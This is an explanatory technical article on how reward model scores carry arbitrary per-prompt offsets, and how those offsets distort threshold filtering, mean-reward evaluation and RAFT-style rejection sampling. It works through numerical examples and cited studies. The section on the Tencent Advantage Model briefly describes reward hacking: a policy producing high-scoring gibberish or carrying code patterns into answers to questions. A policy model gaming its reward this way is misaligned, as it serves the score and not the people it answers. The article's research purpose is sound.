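# Using reward model scores across prompts to filter data and evaluate language models

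## What a reward model's score fixes and what it leaves open

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers use reward models after the first long phase of training a large language model, in which it learns to continue text. After that phase alone, a model does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the unfinished prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A large untuned model names George W. Bush and then continues with stray facts about senators, gambling law and the calendar, while a tuned model answers in two sentences.

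Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the methods that close this gap. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human judgements of responses, fit a reward model to those judgements, and adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Researchers call the language model whose responses they score the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the rule a system uses to choose its actions.

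The judgements usually come as preference pairs. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it, and marks the better response. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 7,118 such pairs. Each task went to three to five annotators, who also rated each response by itself on a five-point scale. Pairs can capture differences that these ratings miss. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

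Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. No one asks them whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another, yet developers use reward model scores in ways that depend on such comparisons. They filter training data by keeping every response that scores above a single reward threshold. They choose training prompts by how low or high the responses score. They also report mean reward, the average score of a policy's responses over a set of prompts, as a measure of how good the policy is. Whether these practices make sense depends on how much of a score the training determines.

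### The Bradley–Terry loss and the prompt offset

Most reward models learn from pairs through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by pairwise comparison. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The formula turns two scores into a probability that a judge prefers the first response:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

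Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. For training, call the response that the annotator chose y₊ and the one the annotator rejected y₋. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's actual choice:

L = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Lambert describes the usual implementation as a language model with a small linear layer added at the end, which converts the network's internal representation of the whole text into a single score.

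Now add to every score a quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt and on nothing else:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

r′(x, y₊) − r′(x, y₋) = r(x, y₊) + c(x) − r(x, y₋) − c(x) = r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)

The probability and the loss depend on the scores only through this difference, so neither changes. The offset c can be any function of the prompt. For example, it can add 5 to the scores of all responses to cooking prompts and subtract 40 from the scores of all responses to tax law prompts, and the reward model will fit its training pairs exactly as well as before. We call c(x) the prompt offset.

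The usual tests of reward models also can't detect per-prompt offsets. RewardBench, a standard benchmark, has 2,985 tasks, each with one prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Its accuracy measures how often the chosen response scores higher, so adding the same offset to both scores doesn't change it. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) extends the point to any within-prompt ranking and to picking the best of several responses to one prompt.

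Adding an offset that depends only on the prompt to a reward model's scores does no harm in principle when the model is used for RLHF, its original purpose. The paper that introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs, treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates this definition and its consequence, that equivalent reward functions lead to the same optimal policy in RLHF. RLHF usually penalises the policy for straying from its starting point. Under that penalty, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e raised to r(x, y)/β, where β sets the strength of the penalty. An offset multiplies this weight by the same factor for every response to the prompt, so the factor cancels when the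 probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

The offset c(x) is free because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Bradley–Terry theory does not require this, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out. If an annotator compared a response to prompt x with a response to prompt x′, the score difference would include c(x) − c(x′), and the label would give information about it. Enough such comparisons, linking all the prompts, would leave only one constant free for the whole data set. The paper argues for collecting them because, if the scores for each prompt follow a bell curve, responses to different prompts differ more in expectation than responses to the same prompt, and annotators label wider gaps more consistently. This assumes that annotators can place answers to different requests on one scale, which is far from obvious for,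 say, a sonnet and a bug fix.

### Two prompts and one threshold

The offset can change which responses pass a shared cut-off. For example, prompt E might have two responses with scores 3.0 and 1.0, while prompt H has two with scores 0.5 and −1.5. A developer who keeps every response scoring above 0.8 would keep both responses to E and neither response to H.

Then lower both E scores by 1.5 and raise both H scores by 1.5.

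| Response | Original score | Above 0.8? | Shifted score | Above 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, better | 3.0 | yes | 1.5 | yes |
| E, worse | 1.0 | yes | −0.5 | no |
| H, better | 0.5 | no | 2.0 | yes |
| H, worse | −1.5 | no | 0.0 | no |

The gap within each prompt is 2.0 before and after, so the loss on each pair stays at 0.13. But the filtered data set changes from two answers to one question to the better answer to each question.

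A developer looking for the prompt with the lowest average score would also choose differently, picking H from the original scores (−0.5 against 2.0) and E from the shifted ones (0.5 against 1.0). The mean reward over all four responses stays at 0.75 only because the two shifts happen to cancel. On prompt H alone, the same policy's mean reward would rise from −0.5 to 1.0 with no change in its responses.

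The preference labels fit the original and shifted scores equally well, so the example gives no reason to treat the shifted scores as a correction. E may be an easy question that both responses answer well, and H a hard one that both get wrong. In that case the original scores led to the better data set, and the shifted scores let in a wrong answer only because it was less wrong than the other response to H.

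### What a prompt mean contains

Suppose there were a scale of quality that meant the same thing for every prompt, and write u(x, y) for a response's place on it. Leaving aside the reward model's errors about individual responses, a score is then u(x, y) + c(x). Averaging over a batch of responses to one prompt gives the prompt mean:

prompt mean = (average quality of the sampled responses) + (prompt offset)

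The scores determine only the sum of quality and offset, not how much each contributes. In the example, the prompt means are 2.0 for E and −0.5 for H. The 2.5-point gap could come entirely from quality or entirely from offset. The responses to H could even be one point better than those to E, with an offset 3.5 points lower. Sampling more responses does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same sum.

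The quality part of the score depends on both the prompt and the policy. A stronger policy raises it without changing the offset, so the difference in mean reward between two policies on the same prompts can be meaningful even when the offsets make each mean meaningless on its own.

A low prompt mean can therefore have at least three causes. The prompt may be hard, so the policy mostly fails at it. It may be badly written, with missing information or contradictory instructions, so that no response could be very good. Or the offset may be low. A hard prompt is probably worth training on, a badly written one should be discarded, and a low offset is no reason to keep or discard a prompt.

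Agreement between reward models gives some evidence about how much of a low mean score reflects prompt difficulty. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) uses reward scores to measure difficulty, with ten sampled responses per prompt. The difficulty scores from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B had a Spearman rank correlation of about 0.72, and more than 9,400 prompts fell into the hardest quarter for both. The two models had different losses and training data, so purely arbitrary offsets would not line up like this. But both started from 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, as their names indicate, and biases inherited from such closely related networks would also produce agreement. The correlation therefore makes it unlikely that prompt means are noise, but it doesn't show how much of a mean comes from response quality and how much from an offset.

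Generating a separate set of responses to each prompt and subtracting their mean score does not isolate the prompt's offset. Those responses come from some policy, so the subtraction removes their average quality along with the offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this method with several response generators, found that its effect varied with the generator, and concluded that no pool of responses isolates a pure prompt component.

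### Why a trained network has particular offsets

Although the loss allows any offset for each prompt, the way a network learns keeps the levels of different prompts from being meaningless.

If Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, the derivative of the loss is −(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to the chosen score and +(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to the rejected score. Because these are equal and opposite, a training step pushes the two scores apart without directly pushing their average up or down. If the reward model were just a table with a separate entry for every response, training would spread each pair's scores around their average and leave that average at its initial value.

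A reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt's pairs also changes the scores on other prompts. In the last layer, the score is a weighted sum of features that the network computes from the text. If chosen responses tend to show some feature, such as worked steps, more strongly than rejected ones, training increases the weight on that feature. Every response that shows it then scores higher, whichever prompt it answers. Responses to prompts that typically elicit worked steps therefore score higher as a group, although annotators compared each maths answer only with other answers to the same problem. The labels are consistent with infinitely many sets of per-prompt offsets, and the architecture, the starting weights and the shared features determine which set the trained network has.

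A trained reward model also gives the same text the same score each time, because its weights are fixed. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored responses with three reward models on a different type of graphics processor and at a different numerical precision, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher. But a new network trained from different starting weights could learn different offsets and have exactly as low a loss.

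Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, tested how well a prompt's mean score can be predicted from the prompt alone. They took 4,000 prompts, a thousand each from general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, and had five open language models answer each prompt 32 times. Three reward models, all trained with the Bradley–Terry method, scored the responses. They then fitted a linear model to predict a prompt's mean score from its embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that a separate, off-the-shelf network computes from the prompt's text. On held-out prompts, the linear model explained between 46% and 59% of the variation in prompt means for one of the reward models, depending on which language model had written the responses. Part of that comes from differences between the four categories, and the figures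 are lower within a category, at 19% to 34% for mathematics and 23% to 27% for instruction following.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, because the Bradley–Terry model does not determine a prompt's expected score, which "need not be learnable even in principle". They attribute it to developers building reward models by further training a pretrained language model. They speculate that because preference sets typically contain many prompts and only a few responses to each, training may bias the network towards one scale for all prompts. They also speculate that some responses, such as refusals, may receive low marks in the training data whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts a common reference point.

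A linear model's ability to predict a prompt's mean score is weaker evidence than it may seem that one threshold will work across prompts. The mean is the sum of quality and an offset, and an offset that follows the prompt's topic is as easy to predict as quality that does. Hasanaliyev and colleagues show that their predictions contain some information about quality, since they can use them to route each prompt to the language model likely to score best on it. But routing compares language models on the same prompt, where the offset cancels, so it doesn't test whether scores are comparable across prompts.

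### Training that does fix the level

Regression reward models learn from ratings of single responses instead of pairs. If h(x, y) is the human rating, the loss is the squared error (r(x, y) − h(x, y))². Adding c(x) now has a cost. Averaged over the responses to one prompt, the loss splits into a part about differences between those responses, which c(x) leaves alone, and a part about the level:

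(mean score + c(x) − mean rating)²

This is smallest when c(x) equals the mean rating minus the mean score, so training moves each prompt's scores towards the level of its ratings. If raters gave a 3 and a 1 to the responses to both E and H, the scores for E are exactly right. Those for H, 0.5 and −1.5, are each 2.5 too low, so each has a squared error of 6.25, which training reduces by raising the scores. Under Bradley–Terry training, the pairs from E and H have the same loss.

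Wang and colleagues trained regression and Bradley–Terry reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The regression models' scores typically stay within the 0-to-4 range of the ratings, so a 4 means perfectly helpful and a 3 mostly helpful. The best Bradley–Terry model started from the weights of a regression model, but it lost that scale after pairwise training and a final step that extrapolated the weights further in the same direction. Its scores on RewardBench responses ran from −33.50 to 2.654, though its accuracy on RewardBench was slightly higher than the regression model's (94.1 against 93.0). Wang and colleagues conclude that regression models suit filtering by an absolute threshold, while Bradley–Terry models can be used only for relative filtering, such as keeping the highest-scoring of ten responses to a prompt.

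Their rule describes what the two losses guarantee, but the level of a regression score can still be uninformative because the model learns that level from its ratings. If raters judge each answer relative to what the question allows, easy and hard prompts will get similar average ratings, and a regression model will reproduce those averages however much the answers differ in absolute quality.

A less laborious way to fix the level of the scores is to add a few coarse labels to the preference pairs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this for a reward model that outputs both a score and an uncertainty. Each labelled response has two yes-or-no labels, one for whether its quality exceeds a low bar and one for whether it exceeds a high bar. Shifting the scores changes the predicted chance of clearing each bar, so the labels constrain the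 offset. Fang and colleagues prove that two bars are enough to determine both the score and the uncertainty. Existing preference datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generate them. In one version, they use the scores of an external reward model and set the bars at fixed quantiles of the pooled scores. This applies the same reward thresholds across prompts, so any offsets in the external model's scores carry over into the labels and then into the new model.

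## How much scores differ between prompts, and what the differences follow

Researchers can measure the score levels that training gives different prompts by scoring many responses to many prompts. The more these levels differ, the more a shared cut-off separates some prompts from others instead of good responses from bad ones.

### Task categories and the Advantage Model

*Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (Peng, Song and colleagues, Tencent AI Lab, 2023) is an early report of reward model scores that differ between tasks. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on preference data covering 61 kinds of task, gave noticeably higher scores to code generation responses than to answers to questions. Peng and colleagues assumed the two score distributions should look alike, but the policy that wrote the responses may have been better at code.

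They blamed the gap for some RLHF failures, such as gibberish that scores well. They argued that uneven score levels encourage reward hacking, in which a policy finds ways to score highly that its developers did not intend. For example, a policy might use patterns from its code answers when answering ordinary questions, because code answers score higher.

In theory the offset cancels, so this should not happen. But a real training run stops well short of the optimum (Peng and colleagues trained for 100 steps). Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also estimates the expected score for each prompt and makes a response more likely when its score exceeds that estimate. If the estimates for code prompts are too low, PPO strengthens most of what the policy does on them, good or bad, and the shared weights can spread those habits to other tasks. Uneven score levels could plausibly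 lead to bad answers in this way, though Peng and colleagues did not trace this in their policy. They did report that training stayed unstable when they normalised the scores with a moving average.

Their remedy is a reward model that outputs how far a response exceeds what the policy would be expected to score on the same prompt. They call it the Advantage Model:

a(x, y) = r(x, y) − (expected score of the policy's responses to x)

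Nobody can list every possible response, so they use a learned estimate of the expected score, with a correction for training responses that came from other policies. Writing a₊ and a₋ for the values of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(a₊ − a₋) − log σ(m − a₊) − log σ(m + a₋)

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two penalize scores far above a margin m for chosen responses and far below −m for rejected responses. Peng and colleagues set m to 2.5 for every prompt.

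These margin terms fix the offset. If we add c to both scores, the Bradley–Terry term stays the same, and the derivative of the margin terms with respect to c is

σ(a₊ + c − m) − σ(−a₋ − c − m)

This is zero when c = −(a₊ + a₋)/2, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equally far above and below zero. For prompt E from the previous section, the scores would change from 3.0 and 1.0 to 1.0 and −1.0, lowering the margin terms from 1.00 to 0.40. Prompt H's scores of 0.5 and −1.5 would change to the same values, lowering its margin terms from 0.44 to 0.40.

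The loss therefore pulls every task towards the same average score, whether the task's original average came from an arbitrary offset or from better answers. As a result, a cut-off on Advantage Model scores would keep responses that are better than their alternatives, even when all the responses to that prompt are poor.

In Peng and colleagues' tests, the ordinary reward model's mean score differed markedly between tasks, while the Advantage Model's scores stayed on a similar scale. Ranking accuracy was only slightly higher with the Advantage Model, at 75.28% compared with 74.75% on the in-house data. Calibration error, the gap between the predicted probability that people prefer a response and how often they do, fell from 5.35 to 3.83.

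They then trained a 176-billion-parameter policy with each reward model and had GPT-4 compare each result with the starting policy. The policy trained on ordinary scores won 12.72% of comparisons and lost 12.62%, with the rest tied. The policy trained on Advantage Model scores won 14.87% and lost 10.38%. The difference was larger on 1,704 examples of skills the policy had already learned, where the policy trained on ordinary scores lost 29.28% of comparisons and the one trained on Advantage Model scores lost 8.44%.

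This is hard to attribute to the task levels alone, because the margin terms also shrink the scores, and smaller scores have less influence on a policy relative to the penalty for moving away from its starting point. The results also fit that explanation. On the already-learned skills, the Advantage Model policy tied with its starting point 81.86% of the time, compared with 53.84% for the other policy. Peng and colleagues report no run that equalised only the task levels.

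### Task mix and prompt quality in two open data sets

The harm from a score gap between categories depends on the mix of tasks a developer scores. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label two large open data sets for instruction tuning, Tulu (0.94 million examples) and SmolTalk (about 1.1 million). The figures below are shares of examples, not scores.

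| | Tulu | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 23% |
| Information seeking | 25% | 20% |
| Coding | 15% | 13% |
| Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice | about 10% | about 30% |
| Conversations with a single turn | 95% | 30% |

If a reward model favoured code over questions, as the Tencent model did, a shared cut-off would remove the most data from information seeking, which makes up a quarter of Tulu. The same model and cut-off would affect SmolTalk differently, because open-ended writing tasks make up about three times as large a share of it as of Tulu.

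Djuhera and colleagues also gave each example a rating for the quality of the user's prompt and a reward for the response. Among single-turn examples in both data sets, responses to better prompts had substantially higher rewards. The researchers take this to mean that language models struggle to answer poorly worded requests well. That is probably true, but the reward is their only measure of response quality here, and a reward model that gave higher scores to any response to a polished prompt would produce the same pattern. Multi-turn conversations often had good rewards even when the prompt was subpar, which the researchers attribute to later turns clearing up the ambiguity. However, single-turn and multi-turn rewards are not directly comparable, because single-turn rewards are unbounded real numbers and multi-turn rewards are ratings from 0 to 5.

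Rewards had almost no correlation with the difficulty labels. The labelling model marked about half of Tulu's examples as hard, meaning that they need complex reasoning or specialised knowledge. This casts some doubt on using low reward as a measure of difficulty, as *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* does. The lack of correlation may be partly because strong language models wrote many of the responses in these data sets. Those models can answer many hard prompts well, but the weaker policy a developer is training may not be able to.

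### Between-prompt shares on HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

Categories are a coarse way to sort prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared individual prompts in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, two public collections of human ratings. Annotators rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and also for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

HelpSteer, from 2023, has up to four responses per prompt, and a single annotator rated each response independently. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the 378 prompts in its validation split that have exactly four rated responses. HelpSteer2, from 2024, has two responses per prompt. Annotators rated the two in sequence, and each published rating combines the judgements of three people. Its validation split has 519 prompts, including 163 multi-turn conversations.

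The main measurement is the between-prompt share, the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from differences between prompt means. In the earlier example, the original four scores have a variance of 2.56, and the gap between the two prompt means accounts for 1.56 of it, or 61%. After the shift, the share is 6%, although every within-prompt gap is unchanged. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate the share with an intraclass correlation, which accounts for chance differences between averages of two or four responses. This estimate can be slightly below zero when prompts do not really differ.

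On HelpSteer2, the share of score variation that lies between prompts ranged from 0.34 to 0.64 across six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For human helpfulness ratings of the same responses, the share was −0.01. On HelpSteer, the shares of eighteen scorers ranged from 0.45 to 0.65, against 0.26 for the human ratings. Three of the eighteen were general-purpose language models prompted to rate responses. Two of Anthropic's Claude models, tested separately in the same way, had shares of 0.60 and 0.55. Clustering by prompt is therefore not unique to Bradley–Terry training. The share for a typical scorer is about half, so applying one cut-off to all prompts selects among prompts about as much as it selects among responses to the same prompt.

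The gap between the scorers and the human ratings is an imperfect measure of error. Each HelpSteer rating comes from one person, and noise in these ratings adds variation within prompts, which lowers the human share. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski corrected for this noise using four estimates of a single rater's reliability and got human shares between 0.32 and 0.55. The upper part of that range overlaps with the scorers' range.

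Noise cannot explain the result on HelpSteer2, because a share of zero stays at zero after the correction. But the way people gave the ratings may have made them similar across prompts. Annotators who rate two answers to the same question in sequence may judge each by what the question allows, or against the other. Responses to the same prompt do have properties in common. For complexity, the human share on HelpSteer2 is 0.63, so annotators agreed that some prompts draw complex answers and others simple ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that the two collections differ in the source of the responses, the raters and the rating procedure, and say they cannot separate these causes.

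The share also depends on the units of the score. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the general-purpose judges, gave most responses the top rating, and its share on HelpSteer2 was 0.32. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced its scores with their ranks, the share rose to 0.46, even though ranking doesn't change which responses pass a cut-off that keeps a fixed fraction. The choice of output changes the share even more for ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts several attributes. On HelpSteer2, the share is 0.51 for its helpfulness score and 0.81 for its combined score, which is the score used in its published benchmark results.

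They also trained their own small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2 data under different losses. Over five random seeds per loss, the larger models had an average share of 0.54 under Bradley–Terry training and 0.33 under regression on the ratings. Some of that difference came from tuning the training settings separately for each loss. With the settings chosen for regression, the Bradley–Terry share fell to 0.41. The regression share was lower under either set of settings, as one would expect from a loss that penalises wrong levels.

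But under regression the share stayed well above zero, its value in the training ratings, so the ratings only loosely determined the score levels of new prompts. The share also varied more between seeds under Bradley–Terry training (0.46 to 0.64) than under regression (0.29 to 0.35).

### Prompt length, conversation turns and topic

To see whether scores vary with prompt length, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the 356 single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2's validation set at the median length. For all seventeen models they scored, responses to the longer prompts had a lower mean score, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. The 95% interval for this difference was entirely below zero for fifteen of the models. The difference in human helpfulness ratings was −0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.08.

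With a gap of 0.39 standard deviations, a filter that keeps the top 30% of responses overall would keep about 37% of the responses to shorter prompts and 23% of those to longer prompts, if the scores for each half follow a bell curve. With a gap of 0.2, it would keep about 33% and 27%.

HelpSteer2's human helpfulness ratings hardly vary between prompts, so they would show little difference under almost any split. Their similarity across prompt lengths therefore does not prove that the reward models are wrong about long prompts.

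When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski included the multi-turn conversations, the gap between longer and shorter prompts widened to between 0.21 and 0.73 standard deviations. The longer half then consisted largely of conversations, so the effects of length and number of turns are hard to separate. Conversations also contribute to the between-prompt shares. Each of the six main reward models has a lower share on single-turn prompts alone (0.28 to 0.45) than on the full set.

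Topic had a smaller effect in their test. They grouped the prompts into twenty clusters by vocabulary and divided the clusters into two halves, which differed in mean score by at most about 0.15 standard deviations. This is consistent with the Tencent result, because Peng and colleagues compared two individual tasks, while each half here mixed about ten clusters, so high and low ones could average out.

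Rewording a prompt has little effect on the level of its scores. Another language model paraphrased each prompt three times, and rescoring the responses under the new wordings moved the scores of the six main models by 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average.

If levels follow such properties, a prompt's mean score should be predictable without any responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a linear model to an embedding of each HelpSteer2 prompt and tested it on prompts it had not seen. It explained 7% to 31% of the variation in prompt means, depending on the reward model. Prompt length and number of turns alone explained 1% to 24%. A richer description of the prompt, taken from the internal state of an 8-billion-parameter language model, explained 11% to 40%.

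These figures are well below the 46% to 59% that Hasanaliyev and colleagues obtained for one of their reward models, but their test was easier. They averaged 32 responses per prompt, while HelpSteer2 has two, so its prompt means contain much more chance variation. With shares between 0.34 and 0.64, even a perfect forecast of each prompt's long-run mean could explain only about 51% to 78% of the variation in two-response averages. Hasanaliyev and colleagues also drew their prompts from four categories with different average scores, which makes prediction easier. Fitting and testing on the same prompts inflates the results. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did that on HelpSteer2, the embedding model's figure rose to between 38% and 53%.

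### Scoring the same responses under a fixed instruction

A prompt's level can come from the prompt or from its responses, which tend to resemble each other. For example, four replies to a request for a poem are all poems, and a reward model biased toward poems will score all four highly whatever the prompt. To measure how much scores still cluster without the prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored every response with its prompt replaced by one fixed instruction such as "Please respond."

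The table gives the between-prompt shares under both conditions. "Pairs" means the model was trained on preference pairs, and "ratings" means it was trained on ratings of single responses.

| Reward model | Trained on | HelpSteer2, own prompt | HelpSteer2, fixed instruction | HelpSteer, own prompt | HelpSteer, fixed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | pairs | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
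| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | pairs | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | pairs | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | ratings | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | ratings | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

When the reward model is given responses without their prompts, scores still cluster by prompt about as strongly, and for some models more strongly. Similar responses to the same prompt can therefore produce a high between-prompt share by themselves, so a high share is not evidence of a large prompt offset. For most models, responses to longer prompts also still score lower when the prompt is left out.

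The responses alone do not explain the original prompt means, though. If they did, the same prompts would have high means under the fixed instruction as before. On HelpSteer, the correlation between the two sets of prompt means was 0.20 or less for five of the six models, and 0.54 for the Tulu model. On HelpSteer2 it ranged from 0.13 to 0.81. For most of the models, then, replacing the prompts with the fixed instruction changed which prompts had high means but left the means about as spread out. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also warn that the fixed instruction may be an unusual input for these models, and a long answer to "Please respond." is odd.

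In another test, which paired responses with other people's prompts, the wrong prompt lowered the Tulu model's scores by about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with more than 3 for the other five models. The Tulu model's scores depend least on whether a response fits the prompt, which would explain why its levels changed least under the fixed instruction.

The opposite test keeps the prompt but uses the same response for every prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each HelpSteer2 prompt with the stock reply "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help.", which is about equally useless for every prompt. If a reward model added the same offset to all responses to a prompt, the stock reply's score would include that offset. But the rank correlation between the stock reply's score and the mean score of the prompt's real responses ranged from −0.30 to 0.40 across the six models,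 so such an offset cannot account for most of the differences in level. This test doesn't isolate the prompt's contribution either, because a stock reply is an unusual input and the models may treat it differently from a real answer.

Some of the variation in mean score between prompts reflects quality, as measured by human ratings. On HelpSteer, the correlation across prompts between a reward model's mean score and the mean human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58 for the six models. When the fixed instruction replaced the prompts, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. So the agreement with human ratings comes from scoring each response together with its prompt, and the clustering that remains without the prompt has little to do with quality as the annotators saw it.

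The correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 are somewhat inflated, because both averages come from the same four responses and a single unusually good response raises both. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the model's mean from two of a prompt's responses and the human mean from the other two, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. The human means of the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the reward models came fairly close to the level at which the human ratings agreed with each other. On HelpSteer2, the same calculation gave correlations within 0.08 of zero, as it must when human ratings don't differ consistently between prompts.

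## Rejection sampling: ranking responses within a prompt or across a batch

In rejection sampling, the policy generates many responses, a reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the best ones, with the same loss as for human-written examples. The developer can choose the best response to each prompt or the best responses in the whole batch. Only the second method compares scores across prompts, so differences in score level between prompts matter only for that method.

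### RAFT's loop and its two rankings

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, proposed repeating this procedure as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. RAFT stands for reward ranked fine-tuning, and one round has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and have the current policy write responses to them.
2. Score every response with the reward model.
3. Keep the highest-scoring fraction, 1/K, and discard the rest.
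4. Fine-tune the policy on the responses that remain.

The next round starts from the updated policy. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) adopts most of RAFT's settings. Each round generates 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and these 65,536 responses yield 2,048 training examples.

Step 3 has two forms. In local ranking, the policy writes K responses to each prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. In global ranking, the policy writes one response to each of many prompts and the developer keeps the top 1/K of the batch. Local ranking compares responses only within a prompt, so the prompt offset cancels. In global ranking, each prompt has only one response, so the developer can only choose which prompts to train on.

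An early version of the RAFT paper used global ranking. Its language experiments used a sentiment classifier to score continuations of film reviews and a toxicity classifier to score continuations of web text. Each classifier measures one property on one scale, so a high score means the same thing for every prompt, and pooling the scores made some sense. Global ranking could still favour reviews with friendly openings, since positive continuations may be rarer after hostile ones.

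The final version adds experiments on general dialogue, using local ranking and Bradley–Terry reward models trained on 112,000 preference pairs. Dong and colleagues explain that their reward models learn from rankings under the same prompt, so comparison across prompts is "meaningless". The preference pairs also do little to determine the overall level of the scores. To bring the starting policy's average score to about zero for reinforcement learning, they subtract 4.82 from the scores of a 3-billion-parameter reward model and 14.4 from those of a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same pairs. Subtracting a constant from all scores doesn't change the ranking within a prompt or across a batch.

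Dong and colleagues still describe global ranking as more sample-efficient, and as suitable where rewards are comparable across prompts. It is more efficient partly because the top 1/K of any pool of responses by score has an average score at least as high as that of the per-prompt winners. But this advantage is measured in scores, so part of it may be offset.

They also tested how RAFT copes with errors that depend on the prompt. For one prompt in five, they added noise to the scores, with an average of −0.75, −0.25, 0.5 or 1 that was the same for all responses to that prompt. RAFT with local ranking and 32 responses per prompt performed about as well as without the noise, while PPO learned more slowly and ended at a lower true reward. Part of this result is guaranteed, because the shared part of the noise doesn't affect local ranking. The test gives little evidence about global ranking,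 which would have been closer to PPO's situation, with only one response per prompt and no way to tell whether a high score came from the prompt's noise or from a good response.

### A batch in which offsets outweigh quality

The example below assumes that quality can be measured on the same scale for every prompt. There are four prompts with two responses each, and each response's score is its quality plus an offset for its prompt. The offsets span 4 points, while quality spans only 1.6.

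| Prompt | Offset | Quality of first response | Quality of second response | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| C | −1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| D | −2.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 | −1.3 | −0.2 |

Suppose the policy had written only the first response to each prompt and the developer kept the top half. Global ranking would keep the responses to A and B, whose average quality is 0.6, and drop those to C and D, whose average quality is 1.15.

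If the developer instead pools all eight responses and keeps the top four, the selection consists of both responses to A and both to B. Their average quality is again 0.6, below the 0.89 expected from a random selection. Local ranking keeps the best response to each prompt, with an average quality of 1.3. Yet the pooled selection has a higher mean reward model score, 2.35 against 1.43.

If the offsets had been zero, pooling would have been the better rule, though in this example it would have kept the same four responses as local ranking, those with qualities 1.8, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.8. Pooling can also avoid a weakness of local ranking, which keeps the best response to a prompt even when every response is bad.

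### What repeating the loop does to the mix of prompts

Each round of RAFT draws new prompts from the same set, so prompts that global ranking drops in one round can come back in the next. With a fixed policy, the kept data would have the same skewed mix of prompts every round, but RAFT updates the policy, training it more on the prompts with high offsets.

For example, take a prompt set that is half coding tasks and half questions. Suppose that code responses score one point higher than equally good answers to the questions, and that scores within each half follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. This modest gap would give a between-prompt share of 0.2, while Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found about half for typical reward models. A developer who keeps the top-scoring quarter of the batch gets 79% code.

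Suppose fine-tuning raises the average score on each kind of prompt by that kind's share of the training data, so code gains 0.79 points and questions gain 0.21. The gap widens to about 1.6 points, and the training data is 91% code in the second round and over 98% in the third. Local ranking would keep code at 50% in every round.

The speed of this drift depends on the assumption that training on code does not improve answers to questions. If each round improved both equally, code would stay at 79%. Real policies should fall somewhere in between, since they use the same weights for both kinds of prompt.

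### ReST and its rising threshold

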